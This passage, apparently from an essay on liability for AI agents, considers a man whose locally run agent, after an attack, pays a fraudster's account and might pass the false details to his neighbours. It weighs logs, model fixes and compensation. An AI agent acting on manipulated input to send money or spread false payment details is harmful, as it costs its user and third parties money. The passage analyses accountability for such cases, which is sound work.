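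A company can make up for some of these limits by keeping records of what the agent read, changing the model after an attack, and paying compensation if a court finds it at fault. When the man runs a fully local agent, these tasks fall to him, although he didn't build the model and may not understand why it chose the fraudster's account. Making him liable for his own loss adds nothing, because he has already suffered it. If the agent had also sent the false account details to his neighbours and they had paid the fraudster, they could try to sue him, but he might have neither the logs to explain what happened nor the money to repay them.
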